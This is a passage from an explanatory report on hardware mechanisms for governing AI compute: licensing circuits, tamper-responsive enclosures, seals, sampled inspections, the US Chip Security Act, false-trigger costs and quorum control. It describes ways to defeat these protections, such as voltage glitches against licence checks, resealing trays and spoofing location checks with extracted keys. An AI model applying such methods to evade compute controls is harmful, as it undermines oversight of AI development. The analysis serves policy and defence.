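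Voltage glitches look like a more serious threat than the number of blocks suggests. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to fool thousands of separate circuits. But a dip in the main supply reaches all of them at once, and a block that has accepted a false licence keeps its allowance while the attacker works on the rest. Suppose each block has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fooled by each dip. A single block takes 10,000 tries on average. For 1,000 blocks, the average number of tries until the last one gives in is

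10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 75,000

A thousand blocks therefore multiply the work by about 7.5 rather than 1,000. This assumes that the dips don't crash the chip, which would reset every allowance to zero. Petrie describes two countermeasures: the blocks check their licences at random times, and detectors reset the allowance when they detect a glitch. The detectors are vital because resetting the allowance erases the attacker's earlier successes.

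Petrie suggests mixing several block designs on each chip in case one has a flaw. One design replaces the random number generator with a counter in antifuses, which needs about 2,000 bits for five years of daily licences. Another uses secret keys instead of public ones, in case quantum computers break the signatures. IOActive's attack is less of a threat to this second design than it might seem, because reading the keys destroys the chip and, if every block has its own key, those keys won't unlock any other chip.

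Ansari compares this design with flexHEG's single guarantee processor. The blocks are redundant, but they are spread across the chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them. A single processor in an enclosure is easier to protect but is also a single point of failure. Ansari favours the enclosed processor for international verification. The two approaches could also be combined, since Petrie lists secure enclosures among the defences for the blocks, and an enclosure would keep an attacker away from the supply pins.

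### The firmware version

A year earlier, Petrie had put the same idea into firmware as a form of offline licensing. Each licence is valid for a particular chip and a set number of clock cycles. The paper's example is 10¹⁵ cycles, about six days at 1.8 gigahertz. Licences are numbered in increasing order, and the chip rejects any whose number isn't higher than that of the last one it used.

| | Firmware, 2024 | Embedded blocks, 2025 |
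|---|---|---|
| What checks the licence | One program | Thousands of separate circuits |
| What prevents reuse | A stored licence number | A new nonce each time |
| Existing accelerators | Possible if they have the right security features | Not possible |
| Time to first use | Up to a year | Years, with a new generation of chips |
| Main physical weakness | One successful glitch at start-up | Glitches that the detectors miss, or a shared wire |

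Firmware appealed mainly because it could be developed quickly. Petrie estimated three months for a first demonstration and six for a sturdier version. The accelerator needs signed firmware, rollback protection and memory that its owner can't rewrite, and the H100 seemed to have all three. But Petrie acknowledged that physical security is weak. An attacker could use a single glitch during secure boot to load firmware without the licence check, and the accelerator would run without a licence until its next restart. Petrie hoped that such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

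Owners could also hoard licences and use them after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Petrie would counter this by requiring each chip to attest, before it gets more licences, that it has used its old ones. The 2025 version makes hoarding much harder, because a licence works only for the nonce the block has just produced.

The drawback of that protection is that an accelerator has to contact the authoriser after every restart. As Petrie suggests, licences that last for days can keep a chip running through a network failure, but a chip that restarts during the failure has an allowance of zero. Operators of isolated data centres may also worry about sending out nonces. Petrie estimates that this involves about 10 kilobytes of data, though 10,000 blocks with 128-bit nonces would produce 160 kilobytes. Either amount is large enough to hide a key but far too small to leak a large model's weights.

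Neither version is in use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that offline licensing doesn't exist on current hardware and that many accelerators already in data centres can't get it through an update. Evaders could keep using those accelerators for as long as they remain useful, or mix them with newer ones. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

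An expired licence can slow the chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full shutdown is too drastic, because not every threat calls for one and it would disrupt other work on the same system. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU falls back to 1% of its performance. Ten thousand smuggled accelerators would then do the work of 100, too few to train a frontier model but possibly enough to run one.

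A full or partial off-switch leaves the hardware intact. A thief can keep a stopped accelerator in a laboratory for years, and any keys in its fuses are still there to read. An operator who wants to protect model weights therefore still needs zeroization, which requires the sensors that the off-switch was meant to avoid.

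## Seals, cameras and inspections

Unlike an off-switch or a self-destructing chip, a seal depends on people to find the damage and punish the owner.

### What makes a seal work

A seal is a mark attached to a closure. On a Vera Rubin tray, it could be a label across a seam, lacquer over a screw or a loop of optical fibre through the handles. Opening the tray should spoil the mark, and nobody should be able to make another like it. A printed serial number doesn't meet the second requirement, because anyone with the right printer can copy it.

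Random marks are much harder to copy. If an inspector covers a screw with clear lacquer full of glitter, the flakes settle in positions and at angles that even the inspector couldn't reproduce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long used a fibre-optic seal based on the same idea. Closing the seal cuts some of the cable's strands at random, and an inspector photographs the pattern of light that still gets through.

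The photograph matters as much as the seal. The inspector has to keep the photograph where the owner can't replace it, and compare it closely with the seal on the next visit. The method can be public, which suits rival governments, because knowing how to make glitter lacquer doesn't help anyone reproduce a particular patch of it.

A seal can only show tampering that happens after it is applied. If an attacker alters an accelerator during shipping and an inspector then seals it, the seal will stay intact despite the alteration. Petrie and Aarne warn that protective hardware added after manufacture may need extra supply-chain security for this reason. A label on the lid also won't reveal a hole in the base. Enclosures that derive a key from their own walls avoid this second problem because the whole surface serves as the seal.

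### How seals fail

An attacker defeats a seal by opening it and then making it look untouched or replacing it with a convincing copy. In the 1990s and 2000s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried this on more than 200 kinds of seal and defeated all of them. One practised person with simple tools typically needed a few minutes or less, and the tools and materials usually cost under $100. Expensive electronic seals were not reliably harder to defeat than cheap ones.

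Those tests are about twenty years old and mostly covered seals for cargo, medicines and similar goods, so we can't infer from them how well a modern random mark on a server would perform. But they show that a maker calling a seal tamper-evident is weak evidence that it reveals tampering. Johnston also thought that inspectors would catch many more attacks if they were shown what an attacked seal of that type looks like. A treaty body could therefore gain a lot by paying a team to attack its seals and training inspectors on the results.

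Johnston also proposed reversing the principle. Opening an ordinary seal leaves a mark, which the attacker tries to remove. What Johnston called an anti-evidence seal stores a secret that the inspector knows, and opening the seal erases the secret. The attacker then has to restore information they never had. FlexHEG's enclosure would work this way when it wipes the key that signs certificates. An inspector could check remotely whether the accelerator can still sign, and an accelerator that cannot would in effect have a broken seal. Like any other tamper-responsive device, such a seal needs sensors and power.

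### Cameras and remote checks

Cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. The IAEA puts its cameras in tamper-indicating housings and digitally signs their images so that an operator can't substitute an old recording. In a data centre, a camera facing the rack doors would record each time a technician pulled out a tray. Trays should move rarely enough that software could pick out each movement for a person to review.

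A camera can't show what happened to a tray in the repair shop, so it works best with seals. The inspector can use the recording to choose which trays to examine, then check their seals to see whether anyone opened them. AI companies and governments may still object to foreign cameras in their most sensitive buildings. Pointing the cameras only at the doors of sealed racks would reveal less about the staff and the work.

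If the owner sends photographs of the seals, an inspector can rule out a flat print by asking for several lighting angles chosen at the last minute, because glitter flakes shine differently from each angle. But the owner might have cut out the piece of lid that carries the seal and be photographing it on a desk. A fixed camera, or a live video that the inspector directs, makes this harder, though the inspector still depends on equipment inside the owner's building.

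Electronic seals can report tampering themselves. One type sends light pulses through a fibre loop and records when they stop. The radio fingerprint that Staat and colleagues measured inside a server could do the same if the system signed each reading and sent it to an inspector. Both rely on a signing key inside the device, which would need protection against laboratory methods for extracting keys from chips.

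### How many accelerators to check

Inspectors who can't check every accelerator can check a random sample. Let q be the fraction of devices that someone has altered, and d the chance that an inspector who examines an altered device notices. One randomly chosen device then exposes the cheating with probability qd. It fails to do so with probability 1 − qd, and if the inspector checks n devices, the chance that all of them fail is about (1 − qd)ⁿ. So:

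chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

For a fleet of 10,000 accelerators, this gives:

| Altered | Checked | Chance of noticing each alteration (d) | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 1 | 95% |
| 100 | 300 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 100 | 300 | 0.1 | 26% |
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 3% |

Inspectors need roughly 3/(qd) checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one altered device, where q is the share of devices altered and d is the chance that checking an altered device reveals the alteration. Halving either q or d therefore doubles the number of checks. Fleet size doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks do about as well against 1% cheating among a million accelerators as among 10,000. But a cheat who needs a fixed number of chips is harder to catch in a larger fleet. Altering 2,048 accelerators, the number DeepSeek used for V3, affects 20% of a fleet of 10,000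 but only 0.2% of a fleet of a million, where inspectors would need nearly 1,500 checks even with perfect seals.

The formula assumes that each alteration escapes notice independently of the others, which probably overstates the inspectors' chance of catching the cheat. Suppose instead that the attacker has developed one way to reseal a tray, with a 50% chance that it always fools inspectors and a 50% chance that it never does. The average d is still 0.5, but the chance of catching the cheat falls from 78% to about 48%, and extra checks cannot raise it above 50%. Using two unrelated kinds of seal on each device helps more in that case, because the attacker has to copy both.

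Sampling also fails if the owner can predict the sample. The owner should have to declare every device before the draw, and neither side should control the draw. For example, each side could commit to a secret number, and the sum of the two numbers could then select the devices. Advance notice is also dangerous, because an owner can use a few days to swap altered accelerators for untouched ones.

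Inspectors may be able to check every tray in a fleet of this size instead of sampling. Ten thousand Vera Rubin GPUs fill about 2,500 trays. If each seal takes ten minutes to check, inspecting every tray takes about 417 hours, or roughly a week for ten people. The chance of discovering a single altered accelerator would then be d instead of 3%, provided the seal on the tray is good enough.

### Whom the evidence deters

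A would-be cheat compares the gain from succeeding with the loss from being caught. If the gain is G, the loss L and the chance of detection P, and a cheat who is caught gains nothing, cheating doesn't pay when

L > G(1 − P)/P

To deter tampering, the penalty has to exceed about 5% of the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, 29% of the gain if it is 78%, and 32 times the gain if it is 3%. Seals and sampling can therefore deter a company from altering a hundred accelerators, since even a modest fine or the loss of a licence would outweigh most of what it could gain.

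Tamper evidence is much less useful against an overt adversary or a thief who needs only one accelerator. It might help a company discover that its weights were stolen or identify an insider, but it can't undo the theft.

The interval between inspections matters even for large-scale cheating. If inspectors come every six months, a state could alter its accelerators the day after a visit and train a forbidden model for most of the time until the next one. Cameras, electronic seals and unannounced visits can shorten that interval.

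### The case for evidence, and the reply

Ansari argues that the right standard for hardware that enforces AI rules is tamper-evident assurance, as in the IAEA's nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. Part of the argument is that the on-chip mechanisms a treaty would most need are also the least mature. They may need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to spread. By about then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in few enough hands for such rules to be practical. Seals need no new chip, so inspectors could put them on accelerators that companies already own.

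The nuclear comparison supports this up to a point. IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, about enough for a first bomb, rather than to make theft impossible. If a state could quickly use the material in a weapon, they aim to detect the loss within a month. This works as a deterrent because other governments can react while the state builds the weapon. But an accelerator with its usage rules removed can start work the same day. A warning is still useful if the state wants to train a new frontier model, which may take months of computing, but there may be no such delay if it wants to run a model it already has.

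Nuclear inspectors have also learned that seals protect only what a state declares. Before 1991, Iraq did some of its nuclear weapons work at sites it had hidden from the IAEA. An AI treaty would have the same problem with accelerators that were never registered. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, for instance, climate simulation.

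Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence as sufficient only for claims about past use, because an owner can openly break a promise about future use. If a state announces its withdrawal from a treaty and then cuts the seals on its accelerators, the other parties learn nothing new from the broken seals.

The disagreement is about what the other parties could do with a warning. If they could resume their own AI work or cut off the state's supply of new chips before it gained much, evidence of tampering would be enough, and they would avoid the risk of destroying accelerators by accident. If a few weeks of unrestricted computing could give the state a decisive lead, a warning would come too late. Nobody can settle that today, but it seems sensible to start with seals and leave room for a responsive enclosure later, because waiting for the enclosure would leave today's accelerators with no physical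 check.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is about to decide how much of this to require by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smugglers from taking exported AI chips to countries such as China. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it and two other bills on chip exports. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it within days, but as of 9 December it was not yet law.

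The most detailed guide to how the requirement might work is a version that a Michigan congressman offered in June, although negotiators may have changed it since. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would let the Commerce Department choose among several "chip security mechanisms":

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the customer is supposed to keep the chips
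- regular statements by a US company, or another that the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks, in which a trusted server exchanges messages with the chip
- other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The second option is a form of custody. A US company can use it only if it has continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

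If the president signs the bill by the end of December 2026 and the June deadlines survive, they fall as follows:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's report to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement for exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
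| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms, if the department wants one | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a critic with no legal training, points out that the original bill set a 180-day deadline for the first requirement. Rehman also objects that the audits are "periodic" rather than random, which could give owners time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The criticism is fair, but "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so the department could fix the problem in its rules.

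The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA has not confirmed this or put anything in writing.

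None of the listed mechanisms is designed to detect an opened chip. An auditor who counts accelerators and reads their serial numbers can discover that a hundred are missing, but could overlook a tray whose guarantee processor someone had bypassed. The sampling formula also applies to the count. Switching on the sampled accelerators and requesting a signed report would be a safer way to count them than reading labels, which a smuggler can move onto scrap hardware.

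Location checks have the same limitation. A message can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's signed reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, and any network delay only makes it look more distant. An accelerator that has been opened and altered in its approved data centre will reply as quickly as before. A laboratory that extracts the signing key can also defeat the check by using a cheap computer in the approved building to send the replies while the accelerator runs in another country.

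Under Huizenga's version, the final rule "may" require companies to report evidence of tampering, whereas the committee version that Rehman quotes made such reporting compulsory. Huizenga's text doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or location checks that need hardware changes, and it exempts chips inside the United States. The first requirement must also use techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, which rules out most of the sensing enclosures and self-disabling chips now in development.

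The later assessment could matter more for physical security because it must examine ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat them "at-scale". Public estimates of that cost are still based largely on guesses about success rates, which a government department could pay laboratories to measure.

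## Cost, repairs and wrong triggers

Most accelerators will never be attacked, but their owners will pay for the defences on all of them. Owners will resist installing defences that are expensive, get in the way of repairs or destroy working chips by mistake.

### What owners might accept

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if the project has high-level backing. On a $30,000 accelerator, those limits come to $300–$600, $1,500 and $6,000. A Vera Rubin rack at the same price per GPU would cost $2.16 million, so 5% would allow $108,000 for an enclosure around the whole rack.

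The parts needn't be expensive, since a radio chip for sensing and a detonator each cost less than $10. Engineering is likely to cost far more. If developing, testing and certifying a design costs $100 million, that adds $10,000 to each of 10,000 accelerators, a third of the purchase price. But NVIDIA ships more than a thousand Vera Rubin racks a month, or over 860,000 GPUs a year, and over one year's output the same $100 million adds about $116 per GPU. A chip maker that builds protection into every unit could therefore keep the added cost within 1–2% of the purchase price, while a start-up that retrofits a few thousand accelerators for one cautious customer may well exceed 20%. The price of a bank's security module is a poor guide to either case, because it also covers specialised software and a small production run.

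Protection can also use up computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's NVLink and PCIe traffic without dedicated circuits would take capacity worth about $1,050. Encrypting the HBM as well would take another $3,300 worth, which only a project with high-level backing would accept. Ansari points out that the published literature hasn't addressed how much a guarantee processor would slow the accelerator down, given that it has to handle everything that enters or leaves the accelerator.

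The cheapest option Ansari considers is to reuse the performance counters that already record operations and memory traffic in chips like the H100. These counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari suggests using them only for domestic rules where the providers cooperate.

### Where to put the wall

A large enclosure is quicker to design than a small one, especially if it follows the standard dimensions of a tray or rack, but it will need opening for repairs sooner. If a fraction f of accelerators fails each year, independently, an enclosure with n of them gets through the year without a failure with probability

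(1 − f)ⁿ

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | No failure in a year if f = 1% | No failure in a year if f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 1 | 99% | 95% |
| Board | 2 | 98% | 90% |
| Tray | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| Rack | 72 | 48.5% | 2.5% |
| Hall | 10,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The real odds are worse, because everything larger than a package also contains CPUs, network cards and power converters.

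It is hard to say which column is more accurate. Llama 3's training on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about 0.2 times per accelerator per year. If every interruption had meant a dead accelerator, a rack of 72 would need about 14 replacements a year. The true number must have been much lower, because the count includes planned stops and software faults, and a restart clears many hardware errors. Those machines were also air-cooled and two generations older, so 14 a year is only a loose upper limit for a Vera Rubin rack.

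An owner could leave dead accelerators in place. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain spare memory to replace regions that wear out. At a 1% failure rate, a rack that can tolerate two failures has a 96% chance of lasting the year. At a 5% rate, it must tolerate eight failures to have a 99% chance. Leaving dead chips in place is easier in the NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where a dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

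If nobody opens the rack for five years, it loses on average about 2.5% of its computing power over that time at the lower failure rate and about 12% at the higher one. Petrie and Aarne guess that 2.5% is slightly more than owners would ordinarily accept, and that 12% is well beyond what they would accept under regulation.

A small enclosure around each package avoids most of this. Technicians can replace a pump or a network card without touching the enclosure, and when the accelerator fails they can scrap both. But the chip maker has to build the enclosure in. Petrie and Aarne also suggest nesting a chip-sized enclosure inside a larger one, to make it harder for an attacker to get tools near the inner wall. The outer wall could then have only seals, and technicians could open it under supervision without setting off the inner response.

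Another option is to put the guarantee logic on the server's management card, which staff can replace without replacing the motherboard. That makes repairs easy, but the card isn't on the main data path, so it may be easier for an attacker to send the card false readings.

If the boundary encloses an entire hall, technicians can repair everything without crossing it. But because they are already inside, the defence depends on guards, cameras and background checks.

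### Opening an enclosure under supervision

A sealed tray or rack might be repaired through supervised opening. The enclosure would first erase its keys so that nobody could read them during the repair. A supervisor would watch the technician, check the new part and close the enclosure, then re-enrol the device by giving it new keys and certifying them.

The delay needn't cost much. A $30,000 accelerator that lasts five years loses about $16 of its value a day, so leaving a failed one idle for a month until the supervisor's visit costs about $500. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators of which 1% fail each year, an average delay of 15 days would cost about $250,000 a year, less than 0.01% of what the fleet cost. A company that rents out its accelerators would lose more, but probably not enough to rule out monthly visits. A broken pump that stops a whole rack has to be repaired sooner, which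 is a reason to keep pumps outside the enclosure where the design allows it.

Finding a supervisor whom both sides trust may be harder, because anyone who can re-enrol a device can also approve one that contains a bypass. Under a treaty, each side could send its own supervisor and the device could require signatures from both, but either government could then delay the other's repairs by not sending its supervisor.

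### A hundred mistakes a year

Suppose that 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each have a destructive tamper response, and that 0.1% of them trigger falsely each year. The owner loses 100 accelerators, or $3 million, from a fleet that cost $3 billion. If ordinary faults destroy another 1,000, the false triggers add little to the operator's losses. They also add only about two interruptions a week, while a fleet of this size would already have about 54 a day at the interruption rate of Llama 3's training run.

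If wrong triggers occur at a rate of 0.1% a year, they cost 0.5% of the hardware's price over five years. A rate of 1% a year would cost 5%, which is all the added cost owners might accept under regulation, leaving nothing for the enclosures. Makers should therefore probably aim for 0.1% a year or less.

To show with 95% confidence that an enclosure triggers falsely less than once in 1,000 years, a maker needs about 3,000 enclosure-years without a false trigger, for instance 3,000 enclosures running for a year. The anti-tamper radio test ran for ten days in one server without a false alarm. By the same calculation, that result only shows that the rate is below about 110 false alarms a year.

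A rack-sized enclosure with the same false-trigger rate causes the same average loss, but in fewer, larger incidents. The fleet fills 1,389 racks, of which one or two would trigger each year at a cost of $2.16 million each. But a bigger enclosure needs more sensors. If each of the 18 trays in a rack has its own set of sensors with a false-trigger rate of 0.1%, and any set can destroy the whole rack, the rate per rack rises to 1.8% and the yearly loss to about $54 million. Letting sensors trigger independently, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, makes the response harder to disable but more prone to false triggers.

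A designer can reduce false triggers by requiring alarms from two sensors at once. If ten sensors each give one false alarm a year, lasting one second, and any one of them can trigger the response, the enclosure destroys its contents within weeks. If the response requires two alarms in the same second, independent errors will trigger it about once in 350,000 years. An attacker then has to disable nine sensors instead of ten, which is a small loss of security. However, the calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and a failed pump heats every sensor in the enclosure at once, which could set off several together.

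Shared causes are also the main danger for the fleet. Suppose a single fault, such as a bug in the sensors' firmware, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of setting off all 100,000 responses. The average loss is again $3 million a year. An operator could absorb the loss of 100 accelerators every year, but few could survive losing $3 billion worth at once. Using different sensor designs in different halls would limit the damage, but the operator would have to pay to develop each one.

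### Erasure is easier to forgive

When a false trigger only erases keys, the accelerator can return to service after re-enrolment. If inspection and downtime cost $500 each time, the 100 false triggers cost $50,000 a year instead of $3 million. An enclosure that derives its key from its own wall may recover without help, because an intact wall should yield the same key at the next start.

Attackers could exploit re-enrolment by opening an enclosure, installing a bypass, repairing the wall and claiming the alarm was false. The supervisor therefore has to examine the hardware before issuing new keys, and should refuse to issue them if the cause of the alarm remains unclear.

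Key erasure and chip destruction can have different thresholds. An unusual temperature could trigger erasure, while destruction would require a cut mesh confirmed by a second sensor. Attackers would look for a way in that triggers only erasure, but an owner who has to use the enclosure for five years may not accept a stricter design.

Even a response that only sends a report can be triggered too often. Under the June version of the Chip Security Act filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), the Commerce Department could require a report whenever a chip's security mechanism fails to provide confirmation. If 100,000 chips each have their location checked daily and network problems cause one check in a thousand to fail, the department would receive 100 reports a day from network problems alone and could easily miss the few that concern smuggled chips.

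### Cold trucks and flat batteries

Protected hardware is most likely to trigger by mistake outside the data centre, where nobody controls the temperature. Many security modules used to treat anything below −20 °C as an attack. Winter nights can be colder than that in Luleå, northern Sweden, where Meta runs a data centre, so hardware left in an unheated delivery truck could destroy itself before anyone installs it. Heat is also a problem, because the key-bearing cover that Immler's team built had passed tests only up to 60 °C, and a steel container in tropical sun can get close to that.

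Insulated boxes and priority delivery are practical for a small card but expensive for a rack the size of a refrigerator. A maker could instead rely on seals and erasure during shipping and leave the destructive response off until the accelerator reaches its rack. Someone could then intercept and alter the chip in transit, so the buyer would have to inspect it before switching the response on.

Batteries limit how long an enclosure can run without mains power. A 3 watt-hour battery would run a 1-watt radio system for three hours. If an empty battery counts as an attack, a power cut lasting one afternoon would trigger the tamper response in every enclosure in the building. Running the radio system for a month takes 720 watt-hours, about as much as ten laptop batteries hold.

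The batteries also age. If they last five years, a fleet of 100,000 enclosures needs 20,000 replacements a year, or about 55 a day. If technicians botched one replacement in a thousand, they would add 20 false triggers a year, a fifth of the number in the example above.

### Explosives in a server hall

Of the proposed ways to destroy a chip, explosive charges have by far the most regulatory and safety requirements. Florentine F lists what an owner would need: permits to store and handle detonators, safety procedures for installation and maintenance, trained staff, shipping tests and classification, containment, and a way to dispose of the hardware. The requirements differ between countries, so a company with data centres in several countries might have to satisfy the authorities in each one.

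Containment has to work even when someone is deliberately breaking in. At a false-trigger rate of 0.1% a year, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have about two detonations a week, many of them in rooms where people work. If containment failed once in 1,000 detonations, there would be an uncontained detonation about every ten years, which could injure a technician or break a coolant pipe above other electronics. Insurers and fire services would want evidence of how reliable the containment is before allowing such a fleet into a building. Disposal would also be a burden, because each retired accelerator would still contain a live charge.

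Florentine F aims to certify a sealed unit that people can ship and handle without a licence. Car airbags are an encouraging precedent. Many contain a small pyrotechnic charge, yet international transport rules let modules that pass certain tests travel as miscellaneous dangerous goods instead of explosives. But airbags had decades of testing and a huge market to pay for it. Until someone certifies such a unit for accelerators, the claim that detonators are ready for "immediate deployment" is doubtful on legal as well as technical grounds.

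Capacitors and antifuses avoid nearly all of this. A 48-volt capacitor bank is below the voltage at which electricians usually worry about shock, and antifuses contain no energetic material. If tests show that either can reliably disable a large processor, there would be little reason to use explosives in a data centre.

### Setting it off on purpose

A destructive tamper response can also be used for sabotage. A disgruntled technician can already wreck a server with a hammer, but doing so is loud and slow and leaves little doubt about who did it. With a tamper response, the same technician could destroy a $2.16 million rack by chilling a sensor for a few seconds, then claim that cold weather triggered it.

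An attacker may be able to destroy the chips without entering the building. Even if the enclosure accepts no commands, its sensors react to heat and voltage, and in many data centres computers control the cooling and the power. Someone who broke into those computers could overheat every rack at once, causing the enclosures to destroy their chips. For the fleet in the example, the loss could reach $3 billion. Designers can guard against this by never letting temperature or supply voltage alone trigger destruction, but they then lose some protection against attackers who use cold or voltage glitches.

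Owners might also trigger their own devices deliberately. A company that has altered some accelerators could destroy them just before an inspection and call it an accident. If 100 false triggers a year are normal, the number will often vary by ten in either direction by chance, so ten extra would attract no attention, but fifty would. A low false-trigger rate therefore helps inspectors too, because it makes deliberate triggers harder to pass off as accidents.

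A hidden command would be worse than any of these, and a government might refuse to install the hardware if it even suspected one existed.

### No secret lever

Davidad, who originated the flexHEG concept, proposes rules to prevent this in *flexHEG*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The rules divide control between the owner and the governing authority. The owner must be able to trust that the hardware won't leak or alter data, whatever later updates contain. The authority must be able to trust that it can block forbidden computations, even if the owner resists with secret help from a foreign government. An attacker who cuts the device open should get only a dead chip with no readable data.

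In return, the authority may block work only under policies it has disclosed, so it has no secret way to shut down a customer. A minimum number of parties, called a quorum, must approve each change, including changes to the quorum itself. The parties could also permanently rule out certain restrictions, such as blocking some kinds of work. The hardware could receive the policies and any changes over a one-way link, so an isolated data centre wouldn't have to send anything out.

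Requiring a quorum makes it much harder to steal the power to issue commands. Suppose that five parties hold keys, any three can approve a change, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of stealing each key. The attacker then has about a 0.9% chance of getting at least three, compared with 10% if one key were enough. A quorum doesn't help if three of the five are allies who decide to act together. Requiring all five to agree would protect the minority, but any one of them could then block an urgent repair.

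Davidad wants policies to be updatable as often as every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. This would also let a captured quorum stop a whole fleet within ten minutes. If the chips stop whenever a fresh policy doesn't arrive, an enemy could also stop them by jamming the signal. Longer intervals would reduce both risks but slow the emergency response.

Publishing the design lets outsiders look for a hidden command. But they also have to check that the factory built the chip to that design, and inspectors who image a sample of chips can miss small changes.

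### NVIDIA, China and the kill switch

These worries became public in the summer of 2025. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in a blog post that reiterated an earlier denial, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (6 August 2025).

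The post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, is also aimed at American policymakers who want such controls. It argues that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure and would help hackers, and that good security uses several layers so that no one flaw can shut a system down. It compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers soon found flaws in it.

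The parking-brake comparison is a fair objection to remote commands and to any licence that one government can refuse to renew. It applies much less to a sealed circuit that takes no commands and reacts only when someone cuts through the wall. The Clipper chip is a weaker comparison, because it gave outsiders access to private data, while a tamper response erases the keys that protect such data. NVIDIA makes a stronger point when it mentions that its GPUs are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. A false trigger there could endanger people, so any requirement for destructive hardware should apply only to data-centre accelerators.

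The post also distinguishes a hardware switch from features like "find my phone", which are optional software under the user's control. NVIDIA has since moved away from keeping such software optional. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The tool isn't a kill switch, but on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it.

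### What lawmakers are asking for

In the United States, much of the argument over the Chip Security Act is about mechanisms the bill might lead to later. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that officials would have to assess further mechanisms, which could include a kill switch or a way to slow a chip down. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, back doors and spyware. But the clause it cites only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring them. A chip maker could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law.

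Chip makers' public objections are mainly about cost and trust. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association warned in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) against rushing into "complex, costly, and unproven security features" that could undermine trust in American chips. That month the bill's two lead sponsors asked the commerce secretary, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026), to start on location verification without waiting for the law, though they conceded that "no tool is foolproof". According to FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies on national security, the House committee's version would also require the Commerce Department to compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. This comparison could show whether rivals are catching up, but not whether security rules had driven customers to them.

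The industry is divided. Six companies told congressional leaders in June that verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

The Chip Security Act is in the final defence bill and close to becoming law. Support grew after lawmakers questioned NVIDIA's chief executive about the diversion of chips to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Another measure in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as capable as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. A sales ban makes it more profitable to smuggle chips and remove any protections they carry.

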